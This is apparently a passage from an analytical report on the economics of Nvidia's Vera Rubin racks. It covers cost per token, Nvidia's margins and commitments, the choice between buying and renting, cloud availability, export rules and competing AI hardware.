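The Vera Rubin total is $3.56 per GPU, almost the same as the estimate by Ibarra and colleagues. The match is partly luck, because the example leaves out interest. Borrowing at 10% would add about a third to the first row for both machines.

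At full capacity the GB200 rack produces 1,439 million tokens an hour and the Vera Rubin rack 4,233 million. At 60% utilisation:

Grace Blackwell: $142 ÷ (1,439 × 0.6) = 16.5 cents per million tokens

Vera Rubin: $256 ÷ (4,233 × 0.6) = 10.1 cents per million tokens

Vera Rubin is 1.6 times cheaper per token in this example. The absolute figures apply only to DeepSeek R1 at the fairly slow speeds the server test allows, and a larger model or faster answers would cost much more.

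| What changes | Grace Blackwell | Vera Rubin | Advantage of Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.5 cents | 10.1 cents | 1.6x |
| 30% utilisation | 32.9 cents | 20.2 cents | 1.6x |
| 90% utilisation | 11.0 cents | 6.7 cents | 1.6x |
| 3 years of service | 23.5 cents | 14.9 cents | 1.6x |
| 7 years of service | 13.4 cents | 8.0 cents | 1.7x |
| Vera Rubin at $11.1 million and 278 kW | 16.5 cents | 14.0 cents | 1.2x |

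Utilisation and service life greatly affect the owner's costs but hardly affect the comparison if they are the same for both machines, though they may well differ. A Vera Rubin rack at 30% utilisation costs more per token than a GB200 rack at 60%, and needs about 37% utilisation to match it. An operator whose software does not yet run well on Rubin could easily fall below 37%.

Once a GB200 rack has paid for itself, the first row of the cost table no longer applies, and the rack's cost falls to $51 an hour, or 5.9 cents per million tokens. Its owner has little reason to replace it unless the site is short of power, in which case a Vera Rubin rack would make better use of that power.

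Electricity is a small part of the total cost. Doubling its price would raise Vera Rubin's cost per token by only about 6%. Hsiao writes that Nvidia presents electricity, not silicon, as the scarce resource in its marketing, which is reasonable if Nvidia means the amount of power a site can get.

### What a tenfold reduction needs

In the example, a Vera Rubin rack costs 1.8 times as much per hour as a GB200 rack, so it would have to produce 18 times as many tokens per hour to make each token ten times cheaper. Nvidia usually quotes throughput per megawatt. A megawatt of Vera Rubin costs 1.44 times as much per hour as a megawatt of Grace Blackwell, so it would have to produce 14.4 times as many tokens. The table applies the 1.44 factor to the measured gains and treats the GB300 as costing the same per megawatt as the GB200.

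| Gain in tokens per megawatt | Conditions | Reduction in cost per token |
|---|---|---|
| About 2x | Up to 100 tokens per second for each user, against a GB300 with current software | 1.4x |
| 2x to 4x | 150 tokens per second, against a GB300 with current software | 1.4x to 2.8x |
| 10x | 150 tokens per second, against a GB200 with 2025 software | 6.9x |
| 14.4x | Needed for the claim | 10x |
| Up to 30x | Agents at 160 tokens per second, against a GB300, measured by Nvidia | Up to 21x |

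If Nvidia's own measurement is right, the reduction of "up to ten times" that Kress claimed in February is therefore possible for fast agents. For an ordinary chat service, the example suggests a saving of less than a third, and a buyer should plan with this smaller number.

Nvidia's later versions of the claim are harder to accept. In July, Hsiao reports, Nvidia claimed roughly ten times more tokens per megawatt and about one-tenth the cost per million tokens. Both can be true only if a megawatt of Vera Rubin costs no more to own and run than a megawatt of Grace Blackwell. A month later, Kress said Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt had risen from $25 billion to $40 billion.

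On the August call, moments after giving the revenue figures, Kress went further, saying Vera Rubin had 30 times the throughput per megawatt of Grace Blackwell Ultra and 1/35 the cost per token. If both figures applied under the same conditions, a megawatt of Vera Rubin would be about 14% cheaper than one of its predecessor. The two multiples may be based on different response speeds or a different Blackwell price, but Kress did not explain them.

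### Why spending rises when tokens get cheaper

With the inputs above, a 100 MW site can power 625 GB200 racks or 500 Vera Rubin racks. Choosing Vera Rubin raises the operator's spending on Nvidia equipment by 60%, from $2.5 billion to $4 billion, but raises token capacity by 135%, so spending per token falls by about a third.

Nvidia captures part of the improvement through the rack's price. A rack that produces almost three times as many tokens sells for about twice as much, so the buyer keeps the rest of the gain. On the August call, the analyst Aaron Rakers asked whether revenue per gigawatt would keep climbing. "The perfect answer is actually infinity per gigawatt," Huang said, adding that customers would be happy as long as productivity kept growing. But if the price of the next generation rises faster than its throughput, its tokens will cost more.

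Total spending can also rise because people use more tokens when the price falls. In 刘's translation of the November call, Kress says token prices had fallen by almost 60% since May and weekly token volume on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, had grown 3.5-fold in three months. If volume grows 3.5-fold while the price falls by 60%, total spending rises by 40%. The two figures cover different periods and OpenRouter is only one marketplace, so this calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for the industry.

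Agents probably account for much of the growth. Kress put them at about 80% of all tokens, and Huang estimated in August that an agent needs 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using a model directly.

### Nvidia's margin and prices

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of making a product. Nvidia reported 74.8% for the quarter to October, down from 75.0% the quarter before. It expects 71% to 72% for the fourth quarter, according to the outlook reproduced by TechPowerUp. On expected revenue of $130 billion, a fall to the midpoint of that range would reduce gross profit by about $4.3 billion.

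Kress had prepared investors for this in August. She blamed "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said the increases had exceeded Nvidia's expectations and would be steeper the next year. She also argued that the shortage was "a symptom of the same demand surge" that drives Nvidia's growth, though customers ultimately pay for the memory.

She did not say that Vera Rubin itself lowers the margin, and its effect is hard to isolate. Blackwood points out that racks combine processors, memory and networking with different cost structures, so a shift towards racks can change the average margin. Vera Rubin made up about 17% of Nvidia's revenue in the third quarter. If everything else had kept a 75% margin, the 0.2-point drop would put Vera Rubin's margin at about 74%. This estimate is crude because more expensive memory also affected Blackwell, but it does not suggest that the first racks were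 unprofitable or even much less profitable. At a 74% margin, an $8 million rack with its network would cost Nvidia about $2.1 million to make.

The fourth quarter will be more informative because Vera Rubin's share should be larger. Even then, Nvidia's published margin will combine the effects of the new racks and memory prices.

Kress said in August that price increases Nvidia had already arranged would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, which begins on 1 February 2027. She expected the margin to settle at 72% to 73% for that year. If production costs stayed the same, a general price rise of about 3.6% would lift the margin from 71.5% to 72.5%. She expected memory costs to keep rising, so the actual increases are presumably larger. Nvidia has not given a new price or a percentage for Vera Rubin, so it matters to buyers comparing offers whether the seller fixes the price at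 order or on delivery.

In November, according to 刘's summary, management repeated that the fourth quarter would be the low point and did not rule out further price changes in response to competition. It also said that all customers had the same pricing terms.

### What Nvidia has promised to buy

Nvidia's purchase commitments had reached $390 billion by the end of the third quarter, according to 刘. Its supply-related commitments were $95.2 billion at the end of January, although the two totals may not count exactly the same things. Shilov puts Nvidia's combined commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

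At the margin Nvidia expects for the fourth quarter, its products would cost about $37 billion to make that quarter. At that rate, the $390 billion would cover more than ten quarters, or about two and a half years. Growth would use it up sooner, and Nvidia now expects revenue to rise by about 75% in fiscal 2028, up from its August forecast of 70%.

Kress told analysts in August that most of the supply commitments fell within the first three years and were essential for making Vera Rubin. Kerravala reports that the agreements run to the end of the decade. The agreements make it more likely that Nvidia can get enough memory and manufacturing capacity. They also move risk to Nvidia, because if demand fell, it would have to pay for parts it could not sell or negotiate its way out of the agreements.

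### Whether the buyers will earn their money back

Kress expected the five largest cloud companies to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Investors worry that AI services will not earn enough to justify this spending, and that Nvidia is supporting some of the demand itself. Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers. It also guarantees some smaller cloud companies a minimum income from part of their capacity, in exchange for a share of revenue above that level. By November its guarantees totaled $118 billion, although those for the smaller cloud companies take effect only under certain conditions.

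"We know some will call this circular financing," Kress said in August. She answered that the developers' customers are real and growing, that outside lenders still judge each project, and that Nvidia's computers can go to someone else if a customer fails. She expected the AI labs that Nvidia supports financially to provide roughly a quarter of its business the following year.

The last part of her answer is strongest while computing power is scarce and weakest if many customers fail at once, because the same racks would then return to a market with few buyers. Cloud companies' order backlog, which Kress put at $2.5 trillion in November, does not rule this out, because some of it presumably consists of promises by the same AI labs.

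Huang's answer was that "compute is revenue", as he put it in NVIDIA's August results. On the call he said he had heard that investors now recovered their capital in less than a year. The example makes it possible to test this. A gigawatt site with 5,000 racks has 360,000 GPUs, which together provide 3.15 billion GPU-hours a year:

$60 billion ÷ 3.15 billion GPU-hours = $19 per GPU-hour

Payback within a year is possible for some owners but implausible as a general rule. A company that rents out GPUs would need to charge $19 an hour for every hour of the year, before running costs, which is more than five times the hourly cost of owning a Rubin GPU. A company that sells tokens would need to charge about 56 cents per million at 60% utilisation, also more than five times the cost in the example. A developer with a popular model might well charge that much.

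The fall in token prices is the more serious problem. An operator that moved its 100 MW site from Grace Blackwell to Vera Rubin would have 2.35 times the capacity, but if prices fell by 60% in the meantime, its revenue would fall by 6% at the same utilisation. It would also have spent 60% more on Nvidia's equipment.

Rental prices suggest that this has not happened yet. Kress said the rental price of a B300, the GPU in the GB300 rack, had risen by more than 60% since launch. 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026) highlights her statement that customers were renewing long leases on the much older Hopper chips at up to twice the original price. Rents can rise while tokens get cheaper partly because better software now lets each GPU produce more tokens.

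The 10-cent figure depends on a service life of five years or more, and the Hopper renewals are also the best evidence for that. But those renewals came during a shortage, and Kress expects supply to remain a bottleneck at least until fiscal 2028 ends in January 2028. Vera Rubin racks sold in 2026 will then still have three and a half to four years of a five-year life left.

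## Getting access by purchase or cloud rental

By December 2026 a company could rent Vera Rubin from at least four clouds or buy its own racks from a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro. A rack that stays busy for years costs less to own than to rent. Renting avoids the building work needed to house a rack, and it is the only realistic way to use a few GPUs for a few months.

| | Buying racks | Renting from a cloud |
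|---|---|---|
| Capital | Roughly $7 million to $11 million a rack with its network, plus the site | None for equipment, but some reservations require payment in advance |
| Site | Up to 227 kW a rack, liquid cooling, and a floor that can bear 1.8 tonnes | None |
| Staff | Technicians for cooling and repairs, and engineers for networks and software | Engineers for software |
| Waiting time | The server maker's delivery time, and about six months if the site needs building | Possibly weeks for a small reservation, and more than a year for a very large one |

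Many small users can't own racks because they can't staff them. Keeping one technician on duty day and night takes about five people, whether the site has one rack or fifty. A buyer can avoid this by placing its racks in a building that another company runs, but that building needs the same power and cooling as the buyer's own would.

The buyer orders from the server maker, which depends on Nvidia for the main parts. The contract should therefore specify a delivery date for tested racks, not for chips or trays, and who pays if the racks arrive before the site has power.

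The choice between the two routes depends mostly on hours of use. In the earlier cost example, a rack costs its owner $256 an hour over five years, busy or idle. Suppose that a cloud charges $7 per GPU-hour, an invented price of about twice the owner's cost:

Owning: $256 × 43,800 hours = $11.2 million

Renting: 72 GPUs × $7 = $504 an hour

$11.2 million ÷ $504 = about 22,200 hours, or two and a half years

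At that price, renting is cheaper for a company that needs the rack for less than half of the five years. At $10 per GPU-hour, the threshold falls to 1.8 years. Interest would raise the threshold, while selling the rack or renting out its idle hours would lower it.

### Which clouds sell it

| Cloud | Position in early December 2026 | Product |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | On sale since 1 October | NVL72 racks |
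| Oracle | On general sale by 17 November | NVL72 racks and Vera CPUs |
| Google Cloud | On general sale in November | A5X, which runs on NVL72 racks |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | On general sale since 1 December | 72-GPU and eight-GPU systems |
| Microsoft Azure | Racks running | General sale not confirmed |
| Nebius | Racks running | General sale not confirmed |

In the November release that TechPowerUp reproduces, Nvidia announced general availability for Oracle and Google but not for Nebius or Microsoft's Azure, even though Microsoft had started up the first customer rack in March. AWS was not on Nvidia's list of clouds with racks running, but Vera Rubin was generally available there two weeks later.

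*NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (Buck, 2026) describes two products. The P7-VeraRubin UltraServer is an NVL72 with 2.3 times the computing power of the GB300 version. This matches the like-for-like gain estimated earlier from dense four-bit rates and is well below the multiples in Nvidia's headlines. The smaller P7-Rubin is for models of up to about a trillion parameters.

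The two products differ in memory bandwidth as well as size. According to AiSeek's news summary *AWS makes Vera Rubin UltraServers generally available* (2026), the UltraServer has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of its predecessor, but the P7-Rubin has only twice. This fits the earlier report that Nvidia's eight-GPU boards have slower memory per GPU than the rack. A customer who tests a model on eight GPUs could therefore underestimate the speed of a full rack, even before counting the benefit of NVLink.

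Location can also rule out a service. AiSeek gives Virginia as the first region for the UltraServer and Oregon for the P7-Rubin, so neither will initially suit a customer who must keep data in Europe. For Google's A5X, Компьютерное Обозрение's *Google Cloud та NVIDIA оголосили про загальну доступність інфраструктури* (2026) reported that the service would start in November and reach Europe later, while ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (2026) reported that it would start in Europe in November. Because these reports conflict, a European customer should get the region confirmed in writing.

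Both outlets also reported that Google planned to expand to 960,000 Rubin GPUs. Nvidia gave that number as a design limit, the most that A5X can connect across several sites, with up to 80,000 at any one site. At the December shipping rate, 960,000 GPUs would take all of Nvidia's output for more than 13 months.

### Reserving capacity

A cloud provider may have no Vera Rubin machines free even after putting them on general sale. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said large committed capacity was mostly sold out through 2027, and that AWS had already allocated part of 2028. AWS keeps some capacity for customers who have not committed in advance, but users reported difficulty getting even ordinary servers on demand.

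A smaller customer can try Capacity Blocks, which are reservations with fixed start and end dates. AWS sells both Vera Rubin products this way, according to AiSeek. In June, AWS (2026) let customers book clusters of one to 64 servers for up to six months, up to eight weeks ahead. With eight GPUs in each server, the maximum is 512 GPUs, about as many as in seven NVL72 racks. For Grace Blackwell, AWS charges the whole price up front and does not change it afterwards. If the same terms apply to Vera Rubin, six months of one UltraServer at $7 per GPU-hour would cost about $2.2 million up front.

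At the same rate, a week would cost about $85,000, roughly 1% of the price of a rack. That is cheap for a company about to buy ten racks, provided its software and test data are ready before the rental starts.

Some customers get access before the public launch. Patrizio reports that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, was CoreWeave's first Vera Rubin customer and had its cluster running in early September, about a month before the service went on sale. Cognition measured up to 4.8 times the total token throughput of a GB200 rack when running its own model, and 3.8 times the output during reinforcement learning. These results are more useful to other renters than most of Nvidia's because a paying customer ran its own work, but the baseline is again the older Blackwell rack.

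### Who gets the scarce racks

Nvidia decides how many GPUs each cloud company and server maker receives, and those companies decide which customers to serve first. Nvidia has not published a formula for its allocations. During an earlier shortage, in February 2024, Huang told analysts that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and to avoid supplying data centres that were not ready for them. If Nvidia still works this way, a buyer with power and cooling in place has a better case for receiving chips than one with only a signed order.

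A buyer's size probably matters too. Kress said on NVIDIA's February 2026 call that the five largest cloud companies accounted for a little over half of data-centre revenue. If they take half of the Vera Rubin racks, about 36,000 GPUs a month are left for everyone else at the December rate. A company that wants ten racks in one month would need 2% of those GPUs.

Large customers can also commit years ahead, which helps Nvidia decide how much memory and manufacturing capacity to reserve. AWS chief executive Matt Garman confirmed in December the company's plan for two million more Nvidia GPUs, according to *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026). That demand will compete with smaller orders, although smaller companies will be able to rent some of the GPUs.

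Nvidia said in November that all customers have the same pricing terms, but two buyers who pay the same price can receive their racks six months apart.

### What AI developers have signed, planned and received

Two small developers provide the clearest examples of Vera Rubin in use. Ineffable Intelligence uses Google's racks, and Cognition uses CoreWeave's. OpenAI's models also ran on a Vera Rubin rack in July, but that rack was in Nvidia's own laboratory.

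Anthropic's access comes through cloud companies. In November 2025 it committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's Azure, in a deal that included Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A year later Nvidia reported that it had expanded Anthropic's access to both generations, but didn't say how much of either Anthropic had received. Such a contract commits the customer to spend money, but the cloud company can supply much of the capacity with Blackwell.

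The French AI developer Mistral has a multibillion-dollar agreement with Microsoft to expand AI infrastructure in Europe. Nvidia said in July that Mistral was adding thousands of Rubin GPUs under the agreement. It also gave a figure of "tens of thousands of GPUs" for Mistral's and Microsoft's European systems combined. Neither figure is a count of delivered hardware.

For Meta and OpenAI, most of the public numbers are plans. The millions of GPUs that Huang mentioned for Meta in February included Blackwell, so few of them may be Rubin. In November Nvidia said, without giving a quantity, that Meta was "planning expanded deployment" of Vera Rubin, which suggests that Meta already has some. OpenAI and Nvidia signed a nonbinding letter of intent in September 2025 for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, with the first, on Vera Rubin, planned for the second half of 2026. In its November release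 Nvidia named OpenAI only as a user of Vera CPUs, which Nvidia also sells without Rubin GPUs.

At the AWS launch, the software company Datadog said that Vera Rubin "will help" it train its models, which is an intention as well.

In February, Kress forecast that "every cloud model builder" would deploy Vera Rubin. If she meant the large cloud companies that also build models, the forecast has come true, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have racks. If she meant developers that rent from clouds, it is on course but unproven. Anthropic and Mistral have signed for capacity that includes Vera Rubin, but neither has announced a number of working racks. If "every" includes Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, the forecast will almost certainly fail because of US export controls. Kress set no deadline, so the forecast is not wrong just because a developer has yet to deploy Vera Rubin.

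Google is an example of the limited adoption that the forecast allows for. It sells Vera Rubin to its cloud customers, but its own Gemini models rely on software that Google built to run work across thousands of its own chips, according to *What's new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in November* (2026).

### Nvidia's stakes in its customers

Critics object that part of the nearly $50 billion Nvidia has invested in AI developers returns to it as sales. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on cloud capacity, and the cloud company uses $7 billion of that to buy Nvidia's racks. At a 74% margin, Nvidia makes a gross profit of $5.2 billion and also owns shares in the developer. The developer may use the racks fully, but Nvidia's own money paid for them, so the $7 billion in sales is not evidence of independent demand.

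The short seller Jim Chanos compared such deals in 2025 with those of Lucent, a telecoms equipment maker that lent money to its customers before many of them failed in the early 2000s. Nvidia told analysts in November 2025 that, unlike Lucent, it did not rely on financing its customers to increase sales. A year later it had $118 billion of guarantees outstanding, some for smaller cloud companies, which weakens that answer. Kress argued more recently, on the August call, that the developers have real customers and that the computers could be passed on.

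The investments are too small to explain most of Nvidia's sales. Even if all $50 billion had come back as orders, it would equal about six weeks of data-centre revenue at the latest quarterly rate. The greater risk is in future orders, because Kress expects much of next year's business to come from AI labs that Nvidia supports. If one of them failed, Nvidia could lose both its stake and a large customer.

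A company that rents from a smaller cloud shares some of this risk. Before paying in advance, it should find out who owns the racks, what the lenders can do with them if the cloud company defaults, and whether the contract would survive a sale. Other buyers may wonder whether companies in which Nvidia holds shares receive racks sooner, since equal pricing terms do not rule that out.

### Export rules and renting abroad

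Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the quarter ending in January 2027. This forecast assumes no revenue from data-centre computing products in China, so any such sales would add to it.

Export controls originally focused on where a chip went, so a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best GPUs could rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has restricted this by requiring a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

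The customers of a cloud company outside China now affect its hardware supply. For example, an operator in Southeast Asia that wants 100 Vera Rubin racks and expects to rent half of them to a Chinese developer may need a licence first. It may wait a long time for the licence or be refused. An operator with no Chinese customers avoids that requirement, though other export rules may still apply in its country.

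Tenants from elsewhere can still rent abroad, but should expect questions about who owns them, how they will use the GPUs and whether they plan to resell capacity. They should also ask whether the operator needs a licence and has one, because another tenant's business could delay racks they are counting on. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and anyone planning to resell capacity to them, need legal advice before signing.

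The rule could also affect Nvidia's sales in places its China assumption does not cover. If an operator in another country had ordered racks mainly for Chinese tenants, Nvidia would presumably have counted that revenue under the operator's country. But with supply this tight, Nvidia could probably sell the same racks to someone else.

### Other systems on offer

Blackwell is the easiest alternative because it runs the same software. AWS made the GB300 rack generally available through its sales staff a year before Vera Rubin (*Amazon EC2 P6e-GB300 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, 2025). It is also offering the smaller B300 servers in more places, and added Seoul in August (*Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances are now available*, 2026). Each B300 server has 2.1 TB of GPU memory, slightly more than the 2 TB reported for the revised eight-GPU Rubin board, so moving to that board would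 not help a customer whose model barely fits.

Blackwell is most suitable for chat services at ordinary speeds, where Vera Rubin's measured lead over the GB300 was only about twofold, and for buildings that cannot supply 227 kW to a rack. It is less suitable for fast agents or for sites with limited total power. It may not be cheap, because B300 rental prices have risen since the chip's launch.

AMD's Helios rack also connects 72 GPUs. AMD announced up to 432 GB of HBM4 per GPU, 50% more than Rubin, with a bandwidth of 19.6 TB/s. Nvidia originally announced 22 TB/s for Rubin but revised it to 19.2 TB/s, slightly below AMD's figure. Both companies published their figures before their products were on sale, so a buyer should ask what the delivered racks achieve.

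The extra memory suits very large models and long conversations. But AMD GPUs cannot run Nvidia's kernels, so developers have to port or replace them. That work is easier to justify for a company that runs one or two models on thousands of GPUs than for one that runs fifty models on a few racks. A large buyer may also want a second supplier simply to strengthen its position in negotiations with Nvidia.

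**Google's TPUs** are AI chips that Google designs and mainly rents out through its own cloud. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, announced two more versions on 9 November, making four new TPU systems in a year. Google's November round-up lists the 8i Max with 384 GB of memory and 17.2 TB/s of bandwidth. Google labels these figures "per rack", but they must refer to a single chip package, which would then have a third more memory than a Rubin GPU and about 10% less bandwidth. The 8tx adds confidential computing for regulated industries.

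TPUs suit a team whose software already runs on them and that is content to stay with Google. A company that wants to move the same code between clouds, or into its own building, is better off with Nvidia.

**Amazon's Trainium** chips are available through AWS. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) describes a new system in which Trainium3 processes the prompt and a second chip, whose memory is on the chip itself, generates the answer. Nvidia divides the work between Rubin and Groq 3 in much the same way. Amazon's Ergo model reached 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and peaked at 2,200 on the combined system.

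Nvidia's Buck writes that the same model, Ergo, ran ten times as well on Vera Rubin as on the GB300 "with high interactivity", meaning fast responses to each user. The two companies' results don't show which machine is better, because Amazon reports a peak speed and Nvidia reports only a ratio. Anyone considering Ergo can run it on both, since Amazon has released its weights. Trainium3SR was only in limited preview in December, with more capacity to follow over the next few months, so it suits a customer who needs very fast answers and can wait for access.

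Contract length matters as much as the choice of chip, because Amazon plans to launch Trainium4 and Nvidia plans to release Rubin Ultra in 2027. A customer who signs for three years of Vera Rubin in December 2026 will still be paying for it in late 2029, and would benefit from negotiating the right to move to newer hardware before then.
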